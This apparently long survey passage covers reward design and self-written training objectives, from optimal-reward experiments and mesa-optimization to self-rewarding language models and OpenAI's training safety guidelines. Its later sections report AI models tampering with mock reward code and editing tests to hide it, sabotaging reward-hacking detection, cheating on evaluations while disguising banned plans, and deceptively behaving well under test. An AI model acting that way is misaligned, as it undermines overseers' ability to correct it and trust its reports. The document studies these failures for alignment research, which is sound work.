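Designers can have good reasons to reward an agent for something other than what they want. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the reward r, from which the agent learns, from a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole history h. The optimal reward is

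r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

where h is the history that results when the agent learns with r in an environment drawn from a given distribution. This is the bilevel problem again, with the reward as η and fitness as the meta-objective. If the candidates include a reward equal to the designers' own measure, the best candidate can't do worse than that one.

In one experiment, agents lived in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. They gained fitness only from eating, but they couldn't eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and many led to more eating than any reward based on hunger alone. The best one gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 to one that was only hungry. The size of the thirst penalty mattered, because some rewards made agents drink so often that they ate too little.

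Why doesn't rewarding food alone work best? Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a different reward can compensate for an agent's limits. In their experiment, a simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm. After the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The bird could see the worm only when standing on it, and it couldn't remember which corridors it had already searched. Its reward was

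r = b · (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + c · (1 − 1/n)

where n is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term rewards actions it has not tried recently. The search set the weights b and c.

| Agent | b | c | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Designers' reward | 1 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 74.5 |
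| Unlimited agent that tracks searched corridors | – | – | 115.3 |

The bird given the designers' reward did worse than one acting at random, probably because it kept repeating plans based on a faulty model of its surroundings. The best reward made the bird search systematically. It gave 0.89 for repeating an action after ten steps, six times as much as for eating. Someone who saw only this reward function might conclude that the designers wanted a bird that avoids repetition.

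Whether an agent needs a different reward depends on its limits. In a version where the bird could see the worm but could plan only a few steps ahead, a learned reward helped at intermediate planning depths. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, the designers' reward led to optimal behavior. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the designers' reward is generally sufficient for unlimited agents. A reward that suits a limited agent may therefore become unsuitable as the agent improves.

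People chose the recency term because they expected it to help, and the search only set its weight relative to food. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) reduced the computation needed for the search by using gradients to adjust the reward during the agent's life.

### Rewards for exploring

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, gave the outer loop much more freedom. Their reward function is a recurrent neural network that takes in the agent's whole history, including the rewards that define the task. The agent starts with a random policy and learns only from the network's output, called the intrinsic reward. The outer loop adjusts the network's weights η to maximize

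J(η) = E[G]

where G is the discounted sum of task rewards over the agent's lifetime of many episodes. Because a lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, Zheng and colleagues truncated the meta-gradient and trained a second network to estimate the return from the rest of the lifetime.

In the first task, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back to it. A hand-designed bonus for visiting unfamiliar places kept encouraging exploration even after the agent had found the goal.

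In the second task, the agent chose among objects A, B and C, whose values stayed the same throughout a lifetime. A could be worth anything from −1 to 1, B at most 0, and C at least 0. The learned reward discouraged B, led the agent to try A and C in separate episodes, and then favored the better one. In a harder version, the agent first needed a key, which had no value itself, to open a box. Agents trained on the task reward never learned to open one, while those with the learned reward explored almost optimally.

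The learned reward could penalize behavior that was still earning task rewards. In one task, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's current behavior. This made the policy less fixed, and the agent adapted quickly when the swap came. The agent gave up some short-term reward to increase its lifetime return, which remained the outer loop's only target.

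Zheng and colleagues then gave the learned reward to new kinds of agents. It still worked when they reversed the movement controls, added diagonal moves or replaced the agents' actor-critic algorithm with Q-learning. The reward depended on changes in the agent's situation, so it could favor useful changes whichever action produced them. RL², a recurrent policy that an outer loop trains directly, did better than the learned reward in the original setting but poorly with reversed controls. These results come from small grid worlds. They show that the reward transfers, but they don't show what a trained agent would pursue without it.

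### Mesa-optimization

In the work described so far, people decided where the learned objective would sit in the program. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a second objective that arises inside the trained network without anyone providing a place for it. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities, such as plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching.

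If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and its internal criterion the mesa-objective. The base objective is the one that training uses. When the network plans perfectly, the relation between them is

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training selects the weights θ based on the behavior π_θ they produce, so it could select any mesa-objective that leads to good behavior in training. The optimal reward problem has the same two-level form, but people can read or replace its inner objective, whereas a mesa-objective would be somewhere in the weights.

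Suppose training rewards light, and the only way to turn on a lamp in training is to press a button, which always works after ten seconds. An agent that pursues light and an agent that pursues button presses would behave identically in training. If the button were broken, only the agent that pursues light would look for another way to turn on the lamp.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may even favor the proxy. An agent that pursues light has to work out that the button helps, while one that pursues button presses can start pressing at once. Pursuing presses works as long as the button reliably turns on the lamp. This argument explains how a means could become a goal, but not how often training produces mesa-optimizers. In their 2019 paper, they describe the conditions under which mesa-optimizers arise as very poorly understood.

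### The analogy with evolution

Humans are the usual example of means becoming goals, because they mostly care about things like food, company and avoiding pain rather than reproduction. Hubinger and colleagues point out that caring only about reproduction would take a lot of reasoning. A child with that goal would have to work out that it should avoid stubbing a toe because the injury might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later.

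Singh and colleagues use evolution in a similar way, as the process that sets an animal's rewards. From this perspective, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that there is no sharp line between doing something for its own sake and for an external reward. The thirst penalty illustrates this, since it has no direct effect on fitness but lets the agent start seeking water without first learning that drinking makes eating possible.

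Hubinger and colleagues offer the analogy with evolution only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, proof that such a mismatch can exist. One weakness is that evolution shapes a brain indirectly through DNA, which limits how much detail it can specify, while gradient descent sets each weight directly. Another, raised in the forum post *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, is that people are born with few specific goals and learn most of them from feedback during their lives, so evolution alone doesn't explain what a person wants.

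This objection counts more against comparing evolution with ordinary training than against comparing it with an outer loop. In the optimal reward problem, the outer loop selects a reward over many lifetimes, and each agent learns its own behavior from that reward. On this comparison, human motivation is evidence that a two-level process can produce agents with goals of their own, but it gives little indication of how likely this is in a particular artificial system.

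### Whether agents pursue reward

An agent trained on a strange reward found by an outer loop does not necessarily want that reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it preferred receiving the reward signal to eating the pizza.

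Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO. In their simplest form, the policy changes in the direction

R · ∇log π(a|s)

where R is the return. A high return strengthens whatever led to the action, and nothing in the formula requires the agent to represent R or seek it. If the delivery robot earns points whenever it charges, training may produce a robot that seeks chargers, a robot that follows a fixed route past them, or a robot that seeks points. All three could earn the same return.

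The argument doesn't apply in the same way to agents that plan. Sorg and colleagues' birds calculated which actions would bring the most internal reward, so the reward was their target by construction. Zheng and colleagues' actor-critic agents didn't have this calculation built in. The same learned reward could therefore be a goal for one agent and only a training signal for another.

CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarizes a related essay in which Turner criticizes the common alignment plan of writing a loss that captures what people want and then making the AI care only about that loss. Turner argues that each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. If he is right, learning a better loss is useful only if it trains better behavior, whether or not the system cares about the loss.

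### Goals that generalize wrongly

In some experiments, agents pursued the wrong goal even though their reward was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this problem, goal misgeneralization, from goal misspecification, in which the target given to the system is a poor proxy. In the best-known case, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

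*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts another experiment resembling the tasks with keys and boxes. Agents trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful as a means of opening a chest. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they still collected all the keys, even though half were useless.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts goal misgeneralization with capability misgeneralization, in which an agent becomes incompetent in a new setting. Better planning should reduce incompetence, but it can make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

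These findings are good evidence that behavior can diverge from the reward that shaped it. They are weaker evidence for mesa-optimization, because a policy that moves right and avoids obstacles would also go past the coin, even if it did no search and represented no goal. The experiments measure only what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioral objective, which is the objective that a system's behavior appears to serve.

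*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that more varied training could reduce the problem, since it gives the agent experience in which pursuing the proxy does not earn the reward. But such experience may be rare. If only one level in a thousand moves the coin from its usual place, an agent that always fails there loses at most 0.1 percent of its average return, even though its regret on that level is as large as possible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses this difference to show that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average return, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, regret-based environment design was more robust than training on random levels, though it did not always find the minimax-regret policy.

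### An incentive that an outer loop revealed

An outer loop can also change what agents do while the reward stays the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) begin *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. Krueger et al. call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as if it didn't exist, even though acting on it would raise the score.

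To test when such an incentive stays hidden, they built a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent 0.5 more reward now but lowers its reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent learned only from its immediate reward and should have defected. In this test, cooperation was the undesired behavior, because it meant giving up reward now to change the agent's future situation.

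Ordinary training almost always led to defection. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. It trained the agents in parallel and, after every T steps, replaced the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. It also varied their learning rates. It ranked agents by their reward on the last step of each interval, and the inner loop still used γ = 0. With large populations and short intervals, agents often learned to cooperate.

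One explanation is that the outer loop selects over a longer period than the inner loop. In support of this, a different outer loop that maximized total reward over T steps produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1. But population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1. Agents that cooperate now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so they tend to have higher rewards when the outer loop compares them.

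This second effect doesn't always require an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs from a special starting point, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. Without that starting point, the agents always learned to defect.

A supervised test gave similar results. The learner had to predict two random numbers with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step. This raised the expected squared error at the current step by at least 0.25, but lowered the total over both steps if the other number's variance was greater than the increase. Learners often acted on this incentive under population-based training, but not under ordinary training.

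The remedy was to rotate agents among copies of the environment, so that a different agent received the benefit of each investment in the future. This context swapping reduced the undesired behavior to near the level of ordinary training in both tests, except with 10 agents and T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased users' interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. When the outer loop selected among 20 recommenders for accuracy every 10 steps, it improved predictions but also made the mix of users change faster, and their interests change faster and further. At equal accuracy, the outer loop caused more change than ordinary training only above 60 percent accuracy. Context swapping did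 not help here, perhaps because the copies of the service came to have different users.

In the simulation, recommendations change users by design, so it can't show how large the effect would be on a real service. Population-based training also copies the agents' weights, which gives it more direct control than an outer loop that only adjusts a learning rule. Even so, the experiments show that setting γ to 0 in the inner loop does not guarantee short-sighted behavior.

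These results do not show agents acquiring a new terminal goal. In the dilemma, each policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting, so it could not represent the future. The outer loop selected cooperation because it brought more of the reward the designers had specified. The designers lost a restriction on how agents could earn that reward.

### Tests for telling means from goals

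Suppose an outer loop has learned to reward agents for collecting keys, because keys open valuable boxes. The agents now collect keys reliably. Four changes to the experiment would help show whether keys are still only a means:

| Change | If keys are only a means | If keys have become a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Make boxes worthless in the outer reward and continue both loops | The learned reward stops favoring keys, and agents stop collecting them | Agents keep collecting keys at the expense of the new reward |
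| Train for longer | Any excessive collecting disappears once the outer loop adjusts the reward to the longer run | Excessive collecting continues after the adjustment |
| Let boxes open without keys, and compare a frozen learned reward with one that can still change | Agents with the frozen reward keep collecting keys, while the others stop | Both groups keep collecting keys |
| Move trained agents, without further updates, to rooms with more keys than boxes | Agents take only the keys they need | Agents take the spare keys too, even from unfamiliar places |

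The first three tests need a control for slow learning, because a habit can persist for a while after its reward is gone. Researchers could measure how long agents take to drop other habits of similar strength. They could also put keys behind new obstacles. An agent is doing more than repeating a habit if it finds a way around the obstacles. If it gets stuck, it may have had no general goal.

A drop in the designers' score is not enough to show a new goal, because a longer run with the φ = 6 loss also lowered the score, and that model had no goal. Collecting spare keys would not show that the learned reward was responsible either, since agents in the earlier maze experiment collected them without a learned reward. The tests therefore need a second group of agents trained directly on the designers' reward.

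The tests could give false reassurance about much more capable agents. Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which an agent whose goal differs from the base objective does well on that objective solely to avoid being modified. Such an agent might leave the spare keys alone if it recognized the room as a test.

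## Risks when AI systems write their own training objectives

In the tests with keys and boxes, researchers can compare an agent's behavior with an outer reward that people set. The comparison is harder when a system supplies its own training signal. Some language models now grade their own answers, vote on which answer is correct, or write the data they learn from. People still write the rule that turns a grade or a vote into an update, but the model decides what the rule rewards in each case.

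### Models that grade and teach themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave an early example in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that reward models trained on human preferences may be limited by how well people can judge, and that a frozen reward model can't improve alongside the language model. They therefore had one model, Llama 2 70B, write answers and grade them. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the answers it had graded higher, and the new version then wrote and graded the next set.

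After three rounds, the model was better at following instructions and at grading responses. It outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, though those three models are long out of date and answer length may have influenced AlpacaEval's judge. The model controlled the labels it was trained on, but the DPO loss stayed the same throughout.

SEAL, from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), lets a model control parts of its training other than the objective. The model writes "self-edits" containing training data and sometimes settings for the weight update. The system applies each self-edit, tests the updated model on a task, and uses the score to train the model to write better self-edits. In one experiment, the model had to answer questions about a passage it could no longer see. It got 33.5 percent right after training on the passage and 47.0 percent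 after training on data that SEAL wrote. SEAL's data also worked better than data from GPT-4.1.

SEAL's score comes from outside the model, so the outer loop can reject self-edits that don't help. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the software around the model. But both SEAL and this follow-up restrict self-edits to data and settings, and a fixed procedure updates the weights.

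### Drift from correctness to agreement

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) also removed the outside score in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. The training program treated the most common final answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every solution that reached it. The method relies on the most common answer being right more often than the answer from a single solution.

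The training worked very well at first. Accuracy on unseen competition problems roughly doubled at its peak, and on two of the three training sets the model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers. The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 harder problems. On this set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75 percent of the final accuracy of a model trained on correct answers, then fell sharply. Accuracy collapsed similarly when the model trained on the easier MATH problems for more than two passes.

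The model's reward jumped as its accuracy fell. It had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This maximizes reward under the majority-vote rule, because 32 identical answers all earn the full reward.

A single problem shows how the drift can start. Suppose 14 of the 32 solutions give the answer 12, 11 give the correct answer 15, and the other 7 are scattered. The average reward is 14/32, or 0.44, so solutions that end in 12 have an advantage of 0.56 and correct ones −0.44. Training on this problem alone would make the correct answer less likely and the next vote more lopsided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right.

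Rewards based on confidence have the same weakness. In the theoretical set-up of *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model assigns to it. The next model is trained so that its change in log-probability between two answers matches the difference in their rewards. If it matches exactly, then

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y)²

If a model assigns probabilities of 60 and 40 percent to two possible answers, three rounds raise the first to 69, then 84, then 96 percent. The model becomes almost certain without receiving any new evidence about which answer is right.

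Later experiments confirm that the collapse is common. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed during long training on self-generated rewards. That model, already specialized in mathematics, stayed stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps when its own confidence was the reward. Three self-rewarding methods also collapsed in *Co-rewarding* (2025). One model trained on majority votes gave "0" as its final answer even when its reasoning steps were correct, because "0" was the answer most likely to match its other answers. A variant that also used rephrased versions of each question was more stable.

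### Shared blind spots

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) looks at whole batches of problems to explain why training on a model's votes helps even though they are often wrong. All the problems in a batch change the same weights, and a problem's own update accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore does little damage unless many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction.

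Suppose 64 problems in a batch have wrong labels, with errors of equal size. The sum of the errors is about √64 = 8 times a single error if they are unrelated, but 64 times a single error if they all point the same way. The useful signal also adds up across problems, so in a large batch it outweighs unrelated errors.

Wilson and colleagues compared updates based on majority votes with updates based on correct answers in five models before training began. After correcting for noise from the choice of problems, the two average updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update was expected to improve accuracy on 82 percent of them. Flipping 30 percent of the correct rewards at random reduced the average update to 1 − 2 · 0.3 = 0.4 of its size without changing its direction. Flipping the same share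 by a common rule based on solution length changed the direction.

This result helps explain both the early gains and the later collapse. A larger batch can't average out the error of giving the same final answer to every problem, because all the problems share it. Training on correct answers still gave better results in the end, even though the updates agreed at every checkpoint that Wilson and colleagues examined.

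A separate judge is safer only if its errors differ from the learner's and don't consistently favor one kind of answer. For example, a judge that always scores confident answers higher would push the learner toward overconfidence on every problem. In the same experiments, updates based on a learned reward model matched updates based on correct answers less closely than updates based on majority votes did.

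### Tampering with the reward

Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward. Denison and colleagues tested for it in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) by training a language model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming, from flattering users to altering a checklist. They then gave the model access to a mock version of its own reward code. It changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also edited the tests to hide the change. A model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials. The rate was low and the training deliberately encouraged gaming, but it did not include editing the reward.

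Whether a more capable agent would want to change its own goal depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) analyzes this question for ideal agents that can rewrite either their policy or their utility function.

A delivery robot that values each parcel it delivers might expect to deliver 40 in the next 100 steps. It could replace its utility function with one that gives a point for every step, whether or not it delivers anything. If the robot judges the future by the utility function it will have at that time, it compares 40 points with 100 and makes the change. If it uses its current function and foresees that the new one would lead it to stop delivering, it compares 40 parcels with none and keeps its goal. If it uses its current function but ignores how the change would affect its later choices, it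 sees no difference between the options and may change its goal by accident. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) likewise proves that an agent of this kind will not choose to modify its utility function. But the proofs don't show that the function is good. An agent with a mistaken goal would have the same reason to keep it, and might resist people who try to correct it. The proofs also concern agents that evaluate every possible change, whereas a training program changes a language model's weights without the model making a choice.

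### Rules that reviewers cannot read

Reviewers can plot DiscoPOP's formula, but when a model grades answers by its own judgement, they have no formula and have to infer the rule from examples.

A language model's written reasoning sometimes reveals what the model is trying to do. If graders see this reasoning during training, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good grade and to leave out its real plans. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, graders accidentally had access to the reasoning in some of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning runs, and similar accidents happened at Anthropic. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the reasoning had remained useful for monitoring. The accidents still show that developers can lose track of what their reward depends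 on.

### Reward hacking that spreads

A model trained on a flawed objective may also learn bad behavior beyond exploiting the flaw. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where these tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to the tests. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases.

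The documents made it easier for the model to discover the tricks, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without them. One remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the misconduct spread much less, plausibly because the model no longer associated cheating with behaving badly in general. If a model writes its own objective, a loophole could therefore affect its behavior well beyond the task, though the context of training also matters.

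### Rewards that users adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton expect agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They propose basing rewards on measurements of the world instead of human judgements made in advance. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements according to the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would then be adjusted according to the user's satisfaction.

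This is another bilevel problem, with user feedback as the meta-objective and the measurements as the inner reward. Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward gradually. If an agent started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources.

Steven Byrnes argues in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025) that a capable agent could get good feedback in ways its users don't want, such as by flattering or deceiving them or taking control of the feedback itself. It could also behave well only while people can correct it. On this view, correction by trial and error fails when it is most needed, because the agent can affect the people and instruments that would reveal the error.

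Silver and Sutton's essay contains a partial reply. They compare the process to how people adjust the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming those goals, and they accept that it doesn't guarantee alignment. Turner's argument that training an agent on a reward need not make it want that reward also weakens Byrnes's case for some agents, but less so for agents that plan to maximize predicted reward, which are Byrnes's main concern. User feedback can correct small, visible mistakes, but Silver and Sutton don't explain how to protect that feedback from an agent that has learned to manipulate it.

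### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (Anthropic, August 2026), provides the best evidence that AI-written objectives can improve alignment. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods, including the loss and the data, to reduce ten failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

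For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores on three to five benchmarks. If a method achieved half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 0.33, but its geometric mean would be zero. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by improving results on only the easiest benchmark.

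The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best-scoring methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. This comparison favors the agents because they could test and revise their ideas, while the human researchers could not, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. In a further test that restricted either the loss or the data, the choice of loss mattered more.

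People chose the failures, the benchmarks, the scoring formula and the test for lost capabilities, and they inspected examples from each benchmark before using it. These choices mattered a lot, since methods the agents optimized on only one benchmark did not generalize. The capability test was fairly weak, because it would usually reject a method only after scores for following instructions dropped by about 11 to 13 points. Those scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

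Some of the checks may also have missed the same kinds of errors that the agents missed. In the open-ended audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and judged them, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked code that other copies of itself had written. A review of the agents' work found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, agents retested the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise a banned plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

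In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. A weaker model may therefore be able to help align a stronger one, at least for failures that people already know how to measure.

### Safeguards

Freezing the scorer is the most direct way to address drift. Shafayat and colleagues recorded the original model's majority answers and used them as labels throughout training. Training was much more stable than with votes that changed with the model, and accuracy was similar. This method resembles the agent that judges changes by its current utility function, except that the developers impose the old standard. But the original model's mistakes remain in the labels, and a frozen judge can't improve, which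 is why Yuan and Pang abandoned one.

A small amount of outside evidence helps with both problems. With correct answers for just 1 percent of the DAPO problems, Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse considerably. But self-generated rewards are most attractive for tasks that people can't solve, and correct answers to those are hard to get.

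People can check readable losses and methods for mistakes that don't show up in the score. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method, including the loss, in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor rejected the method if the code didn't match the description. This prevents an agent from inventing an explanation after it sees the results. However, the methods grew more complex during every search, and people can't tell from a clear description what a model will learn.

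Outside evaluators can find problems that developers overlook. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the evaluation organizations METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. But any evaluation can miss serious problems. After its models acted improperly during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for those behaviors.

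Staged approval gives a model wider access only after it passes further checks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research in isolated environments to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A review can therefore stop a release, but a bad objective can do damage during training, before any decision about release.

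In September 2026, OpenAI proposed adding a check at that earlier point. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and is still developing the framework.

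OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover several of the risks of self-written objectives. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, says developers should avoid rewarding hacks and keep a model's reasoning hidden from automated graders. Bu's Chinese-language report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, says a member of another team should write a report challenging the safety argument, and each senior reviewer should be able to veto the training run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including as a data source or grader. If a model that wrote another model's rewards turns out to be misaligned, developers could identify what else it had affected.

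Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines might not be enough, but that fully implementing them would greatly improve on current practice. The reviewers with a veto are OpenAI's own research and safety leaders, so commercial pressure could influence them, although the guidelines also let auditors check the evidence. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a model that improves itself by writing data for another kind of training, as SEAL does when it updates its weights, could fall partly outside them.
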